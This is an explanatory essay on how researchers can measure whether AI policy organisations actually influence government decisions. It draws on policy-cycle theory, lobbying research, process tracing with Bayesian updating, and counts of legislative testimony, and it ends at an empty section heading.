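# Measuring the influence of AI policy organisations on government

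## AI policy organisations and the stages of policymaking

AI policy organisations are non-governmental bodies, other than AI companies and trade associations, that try to shape public policy on artificial intelligence. They include research institutes, advocacy groups, fellowship programmes and the foundations that pay for much of the work. Some, called AI safety organisations, are mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Several of these opened in Washington in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT made AI one of the busiest topics in Congress. Others try to influence the British government or European Union institutions.

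The question of whether such groups change what governments do is older than AI policy. For a book published in 1993, David Ricci asked fellows and managers at Washington think tanks what results they expected from their seminars, briefings and breakfast meetings. He concluded that nobody could know precisely what the results were, according to Aaron Steelman's review of *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, a later book on the same problem.

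### Who the organisations are

Research institutes produce reports, data and advice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. The RAND Corporation, which dates from the 1940s, does much of its research under contract to the US government. The far smaller Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing in 2023 on the risks of the most capable AI models. Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, a chapter from 2016, describes RAND as almost totally dependent on government contracts, but counts it as a think tank because it does original research meant to affect policy. That dependence complicates any claim of influence, because an agency that commissions a study and then acts on it may already have favoured that course.

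Advocacy groups start from a position and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research charity, the Center for AI Safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington, Encode began as a youth movement, and ControlAI, based in London, campaigns for limits on superintelligence. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advocacy groups and research institutes overlap because both brief officials and write for the public, but advocacy groups put more of their effort into lobbying and getting constituents to call their senators. Fellowship programmes such as Horizon instead place people with technical knowledge in policy jobs.

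Much of the funding for AI policy organisations comes from a few sources. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that it had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It had funded the Center for AI Safety and had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance to Rethink Priorities, the think tank that funded IAPS. ARI's co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, said then that he was funding the group himself. These figures date from autumn 2023, when the field was new, but they show why counting organisations can mislead. Five groups that sign the same letter may all owe their existence to one grant-maker, although a shared funder doesn't prove that they coordinate.

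AI policy organisations compete with other groups for influence. AI companies lobby for themselves, and trade associations lobby for many firms at once. Civil-rights groups press for action on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination in hiring. The companies have the widest reach. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises research by Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs". Such a firm can draw attention to one problem over another, present its own platform as the remedy, and pay for both the lobbying and the research. So when a government moves in the direction an AI policy organisation wanted, a richer group may also have pushed for the change.

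### The policy cycle

Political scientists often describe policymaking as a cycle of stages. The idea goes back to a list that the American political scientist Harold Lasswell published in 1956, though he meant something looser. Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022), in *A Diamond in the Rough*, set out his seven functions of government:

- intelligence, or gathering information and planning;
- recommending, or pressing for a particular decision;
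- prescribing, or enacting a policy;
- invoking, or setting up the legal and administrative machinery;
- applying the policy;
- appraising the results;
- terminating the policy.

On their reading, Lasswell did not assume that governments perform these functions in order, or that each function belongs to a single institution. Legislatures, courts and agencies can all prescribe, and bodies outside government can perform some of the functions.

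The idea of a sequence came later. Charles Jones coined the phrase "policy cycle" in 1970, Lasswell himself began to speak of phases, and his student Garry Brewer wrote in 1974 of six phases through which a programme passes over time. Textbook writers then organised their chapters around such phases. The number of stages has varied. *The six supposed stages of 'the policy cycle'* (Milan, 2014) reproduces the six that Norman Vig and Michael Kraft listed in 1984, which included "legitimation", meaning mobilising support for a policy and enacting it, and a last stage of revision or termination. According to a University of Auckland teaching page, Werner Jann and Kai Wegrich had put forward five "generally accepted" steps by 2006.

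The usual five stages of policymaking are agenda-setting, drafting (political scientists also say "formulation"), adoption, implementation and evaluation. Agenda-setting determines whether a problem gets serious government attention, and it produces things like hearings, speeches and commissions. Drafting produces options and then wording. Adoption ends in a law, an order or a rule, or in a defeat. Implementation turns the adopted text into guidance, standards, staff, spending and enforcement. Evaluation produces audits and reviews, along with arguments for amending or ending the policy.

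Real policymaking skips, repeats and merges these stages. 80,000 Hours notes that stand-alone bills rarely pass in the US Congress, so most measures have to be attached to a bill that must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Drafting and adoption can then become a single negotiation. Governments may also revisit policies after adoption. After state legislatures passed AI laws, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain kinds of them in June 2025, and the president issued an order in December aimed at weakening such laws. In 1993, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith argued that the policy cycle gives no account of causes, yields no testable hypotheses, describes events inaccurately and gives too much weight to decisions made at the top. Weible and colleagues repeat these criticisms.

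This criticism seems right, and it rules out the policy cycle as a theory of why policies pass. But the cycle still has other uses. Wyatt, in *Policy cycle models*, defends it as guidance for people who manage policy work. Lindquist and Wellstead, in *The policy cycle*, call it a durable heuristic for teaching, to which they would add methods for tracing causes. For anyone trying to detect influence, the stages show where to look for evidence. To check a claim that an organisation put a subject on the agenda, a researcher can look at the dates of speeches and hearings. To check a claim that it shaped a bill, she can look at the bill's successive drafts. Both searches work even if the stages happened out of order, because the stages are different kinds of work and leave different traces, which is close to what Lasswell had in mind.

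In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002, later updated with data to 2008), Donald Abelson, a political scientist in Canada, compared American and Canadian think tanks. He separated "issue articulation", which means getting a subject on to the political agenda, from shaping policies already on it. He argued that institutes differ in the stages they prioritise as well as in money and staff, so what a tally of press mentions or committee appearances shows depends on the stage. Steelman gives the example of American think tanks that favour limited government, which are cited often in the media. The federal government has not shrunk, but school vouchers and pension reform, which once sounded fanciful, became proposals that politicians take seriously. The citations are poor evidence about adoption and somewhat better evidence about the agenda, though even there they don't show that the think tanks caused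 the change.

Abelson also thought that American institutes had more opportunities to influence policy than Canadian ones, because the US divides power between branches and lets members of Congress vote as they wish. He thought they also had more money to use those opportunities. Comparisons between Washington and Westminster have to allow for the same difference. Abelson would not put a percentage on think tanks' influence or say for certain how much effect a given institute had at a given stage. He claimed only a better sense of how relevant each had been.

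### Kingdon and the short-lived opening

The stages of policymaking do little to explain its timing. A proposal can make no progress for years and then become law within weeks. The best-known explanation comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon, an American political scientist. He described three mostly independent streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists work out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and "policy entrepreneurs" can join the three. These people invest time, energy and money in a change and look for a problem to which they can attach their preferred solution.

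Policy windows can be very short. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat-safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meat-packing industry. CIPE's *Beyond Research*, a guide for think tanks, therefore advises having a well-developed proposal ready before the opportunity comes. Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, gives an example of an analysis that arrived too late. In 1971 Paul Weyrich, who worked for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute, days after the Senate had voted on it. The episode became part of the founding story of a rival think tank, the Heritage Foundation.

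Scholars have since qualified this idea. Thomas Birkland found that whether a crisis opens a window depends largely on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Nicole Herweg and colleagues split the window in two, one for getting a proposal on to the agenda and another for getting it adopted, because many proposals reach the agenda but go no further. Signé covers both.

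Kingdon's framework is also easy to apply loosely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) counts 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and quotes an earlier review which found that researchers shared its vocabulary but not its definitions. Applying it also risks circularity if researchers infer that a window was open from the fact that a law passed. Still, unlike the policy cycle, Kingdon's model recognises that an organisation may do its useful work long before the decision and then wait for an event it did not cause.

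### An invented case: a duty to report serious AI incidents

Suppose an AI safety organisation wants a US federal law that requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a government office within a few days. This proposal is hypothetical, but it is similar to part of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which introduced safety incident reporting for frontier AI developers.

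At the start, hardly anyone in Congress regards unreported incidents as a problem. A research institute could compile the known cases and show how many became public only because a journalist found out. An advocacy group could commission a poll and present the results to congressional offices. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls people who do this "problem brokers", because they frame a matter as a public problem and leave the solution to others. If the work succeeds, a committee holds a hearing, perhaps with the institute's analyst as a witness.

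The law's effect depends on details settled in drafting: which models it covers, whether a near miss counts as an incident, who receives the reports, whether the public may read them, and what the penalty is for failing to report. The organisation could offer draft text and answer the staff's technical questions at short notice. Companies will probably argue for a narrow definition and for confidentiality. A civil-rights group might back the bill only if wrongful decisions by ordinary commercial systems also count as incidents, which would substantially change the bill's scope.

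To get the duty adopted, the organisation needs sponsors in both parties and a bill to attach it to, most likely one of those must-pass bills. It may have to drop the penalties to keep a wavering senator's support. If Congress stalls, it can take the proposal to a state legislature, a tactic that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones named "venue shopping". Or it can ask for a voluntary scheme first and a compulsory one later, so that lawmakers commit to each piece before they see the whole plan.

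After the law is signed, press coverage fades and implementation begins. An office has to design the reporting form, issue guidance on what "serious" means, and hire people who can understand the reports. The organisation could respond to a request for information (an agency's public call for written views), propose a template for the form, or press the congressional committees that control spending to fund staff. A fellowship programme might supply one of those staff. Without funding, the reporting duty may have no practical effect, so it would be too early for the organisation to count the signing of the law as a success.

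After two years, someone should check whether the law works. The institute could compare the official reports with incidents known from other sources, estimate how many went unreported, and recommend amendments. A trade association could use the same review to argue that the paperwork costs more than it is worth.

The stages could easily occur in a different order. Reports filed in California might supply the evidence that first interests Congress, so that evaluation of one law sets the agenda for another. Or a grave accident might lead Congress to pass the federal bill in five weeks. The organisation's contribution might then be that it had a finished text ready, which a count of its hearings and headlines would not show.

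### Who wants influence measured

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Investing in Ideas, Influencing Policy* (2023) is a guide to help donors direct money towards high-impact think tanks. Funders of AI policy have a harder comparison to make, because fellowships, lobbying groups and research institutes work at different stages and on different timescales. Judging all three by laws passed would be harsh. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, said that if think tanks were judged on getting policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time". The Hewlett Foundation advises the think tanks it supports to show their effect on how people think about an issue as well as on particular decisions.

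Critics ask whether a handful of donors have acquired too much influence. Matsakis argued that the new AI groups, despite their disagreements, belonged to one ideological tradition, and that lawmakers needed to hear views from outside it. Evidence of strong influence would support demands for funding disclosure or a wider choice of witnesses. Critics therefore have a reason to overstate the groups' influence, as do the groups' own fundraisers. Scholars have less at stake in any single case. They would use the answer to test accounts such as Kingdon's and to learn whether easily counted indicators track anything important.

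The organisations themselves need to know their influence for two conflicting purposes, learning and raising money. A group that learned its reports went unread while its briefings changed bills would write fewer reports. The procedure in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023), a study of how think tanks measure their impact, ends with a step for reassessing and adjusting. When raising money, however, organisations have a reason to exaggerate their influence. Abelson's *Think Tanks by the Numbers* describes directors who tell scholars in private that measuring their impact is close to impossible, but tell donors that their impact is enormous, using figures for media citations, downloads and testimony as proof. The AI Policy Institute, another group founded in 2023, told Semafor within about two months of its launch that it had met two dozen lawmakers.

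## What counts as influence

When the AI Policy Institute counted its meetings with lawmakers, it was reporting access. Whether any of those lawmakers then did something they would not otherwise have done is a separate question, and a much harder one. People who discuss policy organisations often confuse four things:

- activity: what an organisation does, such as publishing reports, writing letters and holding briefings;
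- access: contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting, an invitation to testify or a seat on an advisory body;
- preference attainment: how close the final policy comes to what the organisation asked for, whatever the cause;
- influence: a difference in a policy decision or its content that would not have occurred without the organisation's action.

An organisation can be busy, have good access and get the policy it wanted without having any influence, because the minister may have chosen that policy before the organisation was founded. An organisation can also have influence with little visible activity. In a paper on lobbying in Washington, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of existing policy do far less than the people trying to change it, but usually get their way. Ranking organisations by activity would therefore place many of those likely to lose at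 the top.

The definition of influence above is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, under which A has power over B when A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the European Union, cites Dahl but measures only the lobbyists' resources, such as money, staff and connections. Ruohonen concedes that this sacrifices depth and realism to avoid the problem of measuring power itself. Power is hard to measure because researchers can read the law that passed but not the counterfactual, the law that would have passed if the organisation had not been involved.

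### One outcome, four amounts of influence

Suppose the strictness of a rule on AI developers runs from 0 to 10. There is no rule yet, so the status quo is 0. An organisation wants 10, and the government adopts 6. Preference attainment is one minus the remaining distance as a share of the whole scale:

1 − |10 − 6| / 10 = 0.6

Influence is the distance between the organisation's wish and the counterfactual, minus the distance between its wish and the actual outcome:

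|10 − counterfactual| − |10 − 6|

If the government would have chosen 6 anyway, the organisation's influence is zero. If it would have chosen 3, the influence is 3 points. If it would have chosen 8 had the organisation's campaign not irritated a crucial committee chair, the influence is minus 2 points.

A few years later, the rule stands at 6 and a new government plans to weaken it to 2. The organisation defeats the plan, so the rule stays at 6. Anyone who measures influence by how far policy moved would give the organisation no credit, although it made a difference of 4 points.

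| Situation | Starting point | Without the organisation | Outcome | Preference attainment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government had already decided | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Organisation strengthened the rule | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Campaign backfired | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Organisation blocked a weakening | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 |

The last row describes a common situation in AI policy. Congress dropped the proposed ten-year ban on certain state AI laws in July 2025, and the groups that had fought it had no new statute to show their donors. It is less clear whether their opposition was decisive, since state attorneys general and governors also fought the ban.

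A single scale also hides differences between issues. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group may get its way on only 20 per cent of the issues in a negotiation and still be quite influential, if those are the issues it cares about most. An AI safety organisation might lose on fines, deadlines and publication but win on which models the rule covers, and be satisfied with the result. Researchers can split the rule into narrower questions, but then they have to find out what every group wanted on each one.

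### Why agreement does not prove influence

The simplest explanation for agreement without influence is a shared cause. A serious accident could prompt a think tank to call for incident reporting and a senator to draft a bill in the same week. Public opinion can also be a shared cause, and Dür warns that researchers may overestimate a group's influence when the public already backs its position. If an advocacy group publishes a poll showing large majorities for its proposal, the poll is therefore also evidence that public opinion, rather than the group, may explain the proposal's success.

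Political scientists have known since the 1960s that lobbyists mostly talk to people who agree with them, and found it puzzling. If lobbying worked by trading campaign money for votes, or by persuasion, lobbyists should concentrate on the undecided. The prices implied by vote buying also look too low. One careful study of votes on American farm bills implied that political action committees, which channel campaign donations, had bought votes with as little as $130 to $180 in extra contributions.

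*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying helps legislators pursue goals they already have, rather than changing what they want. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist knows one issue well and can supply policy analysis, political intelligence (who is wavering, what the other side plans) and labour. In economic terms, this help moves the legislator's budget line and leaves her preferences unchanged.

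Hall and Deardorff distinguish two forms of help that lobbyists give legislators. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give, her office saves some hours, and she may spend most of them on other issues. This help is like an unrestricted grant. But if the lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, the legislator has to contribute something herself, for example by telling an assistant to drop other work, develop the details and build support among colleagues. This help is like a matching grant, and it pulls her effort towards the lobbyist's issue. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is of this second kind. They predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, seldom approach uncommitted legislators and leave opponents alone.

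The theory of lobbying as a legislative subsidy suits AI policy organisations rather well. It explains why congressional offices welcome think tanks that can offer neither campaign money nor a mass membership, which is hard to explain if groups have to buy access. Many offices also probably lack expertise in AI, so help with it may be worth more to them than help with other subjects. When a fellowship programme pays the salary of a fellow on a congressional staff, it subsidises the office almost literally.

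The theory implies that votes are a poor measure of influence. If the senators whom an organisation briefed voted for its bill at twice the rate of other senators, that may only show whom it chose to brief. It is better to ask whether an allied senator would have written the amendment, or pushed it as hard, without help. If she would have, the organisation had no influence through her, but if she would not have found the time, it may have changed the law without changing anyone's mind. Hall and Deardorff claim only that the conditions for persuasion are relatively uncommon, not that lobbyists never persuade anyone.

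Officials may also make concessions before anyone lobbies for them. Dür gives the example of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform and writes its proposals accordingly. The farm lobbies then have little need to lobby, so a researcher looking for lobbying finds almost none. Business also has what political scientists call structural power, because governments worry about where firms will invest even if no firm makes a threat. AI companies can benefit from that worry. AI safety organisations have no data centres to move abroad, so officials have less reason to anticipate what they want.

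Opposing lobbies can hide each other's influence. Suppose the government would choose 5 on a policy scale if nobody lobbied it. An AI safety organisation acting alone would raise this to 8, and a trade association acting alone would lower it to 2. If both lobby and the government chooses 5, the outcome is the same as if neither had. But without the safety organisation it would have been 2, so the organisation's influence was 3 points. The same calculation gives the trade association 3 points in the other direction.

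Sometimes every organisation involved claims credit for a policy. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted on the think tank website On Think Tanks, compared this to the several men who claimed to be the father of Anna Nicole Smith's baby. He said that public policy has no equivalent of a DNA test to settle such claims.

Even perfect knowledge of the counterfactuals would not always settle a dispute over credit. Suppose two organisations campaign for the same rule and the government moves 3 points, from 3 to 6. If either campaign would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero even though together they moved policy 3 points. If the government needed to hear from both, removing either one loses all 3 points, so each can truthfully claim 3 points, for a total of 6. A foundation that adds up its grantees' claims may therefore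 count the same rule several times. In such cases it makes more sense to assess the organisations together and accept that there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

### Issues that never come to a decision

All of these examples start from a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that looking only at decisions misses part of what powerful people do. Some groups win open disputes, while others use their position to keep disputes from opening, which leaves no hearing or vote for a researcher to study. Steven Lukes added a third form of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), suggesting that the most effective power might shape what people want, so that they never form the grievance that would lead to a dispute.

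If AI companies convinced committee chairs that legal liability for AI developers was not worth a hearing, they would be exercising Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power. If legislators came to assume that their country must build the most powerful AI first, and slower development no longer occurred to them, that would be closer to the kind of power Lukes described. Critics similarly complain that AI safety organisations' talk of future catastrophe takes up attention that discrimination and other present harms deserve.

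These arguments are difficult to test. An issue may be missing from the agenda because someone kept it off, or because hardly anyone cared about it. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence that an alternative was suppressed, such as a hearing that a committee planned and then cancelled after a call from a donor. Lukes's version is even harder to test, because the researcher has to say what people would have wanted if nobody had shaped their wants.

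Political scientists have paid too little attention to the agenda, according to Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016). They argue that members of Congress need the support of well-funded interests and signal sympathy by talking about the problems those interests care about. This matters even if no bill passes, because the talk takes up time that might have gone to other problems.

The way researchers choose cases can make the gap worse. A sample of proposals that the European Commission has sent to the Parliament and Council leaves out everything that lobbyists blocked earlier. Dür also describes a directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped the text before the Commission approved it and had no reason to lobby again. An observer might conclude that those groups were weak.

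### Dür's three methods

When asked which indicators best show a think tank's influence, David Frum, a former White House speechwriter and former fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, answered, "None. You can't measure influence." Dür is more hopeful. He treats measuring influence as an ordinary problem of establishing cause and effect, and sorts the attempts to solve it into three methods.

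Researchers who use preference attainment compare the final policy with what each group wanted. They can study many decisions at once and pick up the effects of secret lobbying or structural power, since any kind of influence should show up in the outcome. Some try to build in a counterfactual. Schneider and Baltz, whose work Dür reviews, studied 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. They measured the distance between each group's ideal and the lead ministry's initial position, then subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final national position. This is the calculation in the strictness example, with the ministry's initial position standing in for the counterfactual. It works only if the group had not influenced that initial position. If the ministry had already allowed for a lobby's reaction, the lobby would look powerless.

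Finding out what a group really wants can be difficult too. An organisation may ask for 10 because it hopes to get 6. Comparing groups' positions with outcomes is also biased against groups with ambitious demands. Verschuren and Arts compared pairs of actors by whose position was closer to the final decision, and applied the method to the 1992 climate convention. The United States scored substantially lower on influence than the EU or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects this is because the method rewards closeness to the outcome and ignores how far an actor moved it. By that standard, a moderate think tank that asks for 6 and does nothing would score higher than an AI safety organisation that asks for 10 and moves the government from 3 to 6.

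Attributed influence is the influence that participants or observers say an organisation had, usually in surveys or interviews. Asking them is fairly simple and can cover every channel of influence at once, but it measures perceptions. For example, in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations.

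Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one decision against evidence on each step that led to it. The researcher looks at what a group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how those people responded and what changed. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty behind the EU's single market. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

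The method lets researchers examine rival explanations closely, but their evidence usually has gaps. If the crucial conversation took place in private, a strict researcher may mistake a missing record for a lack of influence. Researchers also disagree about how much change is enough to count as influence. An oil companies' forum once helped to defeat a proposed European compensation fund for oil pollution, which it had vehemently opposed. The case study still describes the forum as not particularly influential, because it affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, reasonably enough, since the forum got what it wanted. Technical questions also matter a great deal in AI policy, where a change in the computing threshold that defines a "frontier" model could exempt much of the industry.

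Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends using them together. One existing procedure combines the organisation's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's analysis. Dür admits that nobody has a rule for what to do when the methods disagree. There are still few major AI laws, which makes large statistical comparisons difficult, so researchers have to rely heavily on process tracing for now.

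### Hoop tests, smoking guns and Bayes' rule

Political scientists grade the usefulness of evidence in process tracing by what a researcher could conclude from finding it, or from looking for it and not finding it. In the invented example of a federal law on reporting AI incidents, an organisation might claim that it caused Congress to set a 72-hour deadline.

A hoop test is one that the claim must pass to remain possible. Here, the organisation must have proposed the 72-hour deadline before it appeared in the bill. If the organisation first mentioned the figure a week later, the claim is ruled out. If the dates fit, the claim remains possible but is far from proven, because other groups may have proposed the same deadline.

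Unlike a hoop test, a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim if passed but weakens it only a little if failed. For example, a researcher might find an email in which the committee's lead drafter writes that the chair wanted 30 days until the organisation's briefing changed her mind. This would be strong evidence of influence, but such emails rarely exist even when the claim is true, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against it. Mahoney describes hoop tests as ways to eliminate hypotheses and smoking-gun tests as ways to confirm them, and notes that both weaken into a "straw in the wind" when there is enough doubt about the evidence. A photograph of the organisation's director at the signing ceremony would be a straw in the wind even without such doubt. Doubly decisive tests confirm one explanation and rule out the others, but according to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators,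 such evidence is rarely available.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on these judgements. According to *Bayesian Answers*, a textbook chapter on causal questions, the calculation depends on how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, how unique it is to that hypothesis, and what the researcher already knew. Say the researcher starts by giving the organisation's claim a probability of 0.3. She then finds that the 72-hour deadline entered the draft the day after the organisation briefed the committee's staff. She thinks there was a 0.8 chance of seeing this if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. Her new probability is:

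(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

So the claim has gone from probably false to probably true, though it is still far from certain. If she had instead found that the deadline was already in the draft before the briefing, the probability would have fallen to about 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.31 on the same evidence. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would take the original researcher from 0.63 to 0.87. Accounts from two staff members are not independent if they agree because the two have discussed the matter.

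The same arithmetic, again starting from a probability of 0.3, shows why hoop tests and smoking guns behave differently. If a claim has a 0.95 chance of passing a hoop test when it is true and a 0.5 chance when it is false, a pass raises its probability only to 0.45, while a failure lowers it to 0.04. If the chances for a smoking gun are 0.3 and 0.02, a pass raises the probability to 0.87, while a failure lowers it only to 0.23.

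These inputs are judgements, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose them to produce it. Writing them down at least lets a critic object to a specific number. Befani and Stedman-Bryce applied a version of this approach, called contribution tracing, to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. According to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, contribution tracing reduces confirmation bias because evaluators have explicit criteria for what evidence to collect and how much confidence to place in it.

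A probability of 0.63 is also easy to misread as a 63 per cent share of the credit, or as a measure of how much the organisation changed policy. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of a toolkit from a development research institute, states that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect.

Rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Zaks showed that they can also coincide, overlap or include one another, and a 2019 addendum to Collier (2011), a guide to the tests, draws on that work. The committee chair may already have wanted a short deadline and taken the 72-hour figure from the organisation. Evidence of her earlier views would then do little to weaken the organisation's claim about the number, but it would reduce how much difference the organisation can claim to have made.

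### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Process tracing can't show whether a case is typical. The best evidence on that comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which reports a large project in the United States. Earlier researchers had tended to choose famous disputes or issues that reached a final vote. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on, including obscure ones.

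They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving groups that filed more reports a greater chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on, "literally the last item that had crossed their desk". This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to the payment of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

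For each issue, *Lobbying and Policy Change* identified "sides", meaning sets of people who wanted the same outcome whether or not they worked together. It counted 214 sides and 2,221 major advocates, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists and officials work together on aims they already share.

A group's resources, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and membership, were poor predictors of whether it got what it wanted. No correlation between a resource and success reached 0.10. When the sides on each issue were compared, the side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

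One reason is that rich and poor groups often joined the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish an excise tax recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations, which agreed with the aim and gave the campaign a public face, though the campaign still failed. The other reason is that a strong push by one side tends to provoke strong opposition. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a very large imbalance of resources. Of these, the richer side won six of the seven in which it defended existing policy, and policy changed in five of the twelve in which the richer side wanted change.

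The status quo had a much stronger effect. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When policy did change, the change was more often large than modest. The White House's position mattered more than any lobby's wealth. In the study's statistical model, defenders of existing policy had a 0.88 chance of prevailing over two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 0.29 chance if it was.

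Popular summaries can make lobbyists seem less influential than this evidence suggests. According to the publisher's description on the Chicago Reference website, 60 per cent of recent lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. But on most issues somebody was lobbying to keep policy as it was, and those lobbyists succeeded when nothing changed.

A deeper problem with reading the book as a measure of influence is that it records preference attainment, or whether each side got what it wanted. If two evenly matched lobbies cancel each other out, neither side's resources will predict the result, yet either side would have lost badly if it had not lobbied. So the weak correlations are good evidence that money does not reliably buy policy, but they do little to show that lobbying makes no difference.

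Wealth may also have influenced policy earlier, in the rounds of policymaking that produced the status quo, or in determining which issues anyone lobbied on at all. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the book's own view that money guarantees a part in the contest over policy and that the issues of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the book with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of powerful interest groups do help to predict which policies governments adopt. It suggests that a small, entrenched top tier of groups has real influence, while the total spending on each side cancels out. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the weak correlations.

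For AI policy organisations, the most useful finding may be how often policy doesn't change. The sample is more than twenty years old and leans towards issues that involved Congress, so its percentages won't transfer exactly, but they give a researcher a starting point for a prior. Bills usually fail, so if an organisation says it blocked one, she should ask for evidence that the bill would otherwise have passed. A claim to have got a law through at least points to something unusual, but if the White House also wanted the law, she should first examine whether that explains why it passed.

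## Testimony before legislatures

Abelson described think-tank directors who gave donors counts of their testimony as proof of influence. Testimony has some advantages over the media citations and downloads they also offered, because a committee has to invite the witness and the transcript shows who spoke, when and to which legislators. But testimony is evidence of access rather than influence, and even as a measure of access, the number depends on how the researcher counts.

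### Hearings, witnesses and labels

A researcher first has to decide which hearings to count. Searching hearing titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss a session on chip exports or the annual defence bill, where Congress may settle important questions about AI, but searching for any mention of AI would bring in many hearings mainly about other subjects. Committees of the US Congress also hold hearings for different purposes. They gather views on legislation, oversee federal agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. A think tank has far more chance to testify at hearings on legislation than at hearings on nominees.

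A count of testimony also depends on the unit used and whether written evidence is included. If one analyst from an institute testifies ten times, that can be counted as one witness, one organisation or ten appearances. In the British Parliament, anyone may send a written submission to a select committee's inquiry, but people give oral evidence by invitation. Adding the two together would mix how much an organisation writes with how much committees want to hear from it.

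Labelling the witnesses is the hardest part, because many have more than one job or have recently changed jobs. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of American witnesses and avoids some of these problems by using broad categories. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. Ban, Park and You matched witnesses' affiliations against a list of more than a million names, which they compiled from lobbying reports, donation records and similar sources, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types.

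Federal officials made up 25 per cent of the witnesses, state and local governments 10.6 per cent, corporations 8.9 per cent, non-profit groups 7.5 per cent and trade associations 6.5 per cent. Think tanks and universities, counted as one category, made up 8.5 per cent. AI policy organisations would therefore be split between categories. A research institute such as CSET would be counted with university scientists, while an advocacy group would probably be counted with non-profits such as the Environmental Defense Fund.

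The number of House witnesses peaked at 29,665 in the two years from 1977, and Congress now hears from about a fifth as many people as it did in the late 1970s. Over the whole period, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities gradually rose. Because the total fell, a think tank that testified as often in 2018 as in 1978 would have made up a larger share of witnesses.

An organisation could testify at more AI hearings while its share of the testimony falls. Say it testifies three times in a year when 120 people give evidence on AI, and six times two years later, when 480 people do. Its count has doubled, which its annual report would presumably mention, but its share has fallen from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent.

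### Who gets invited, and when

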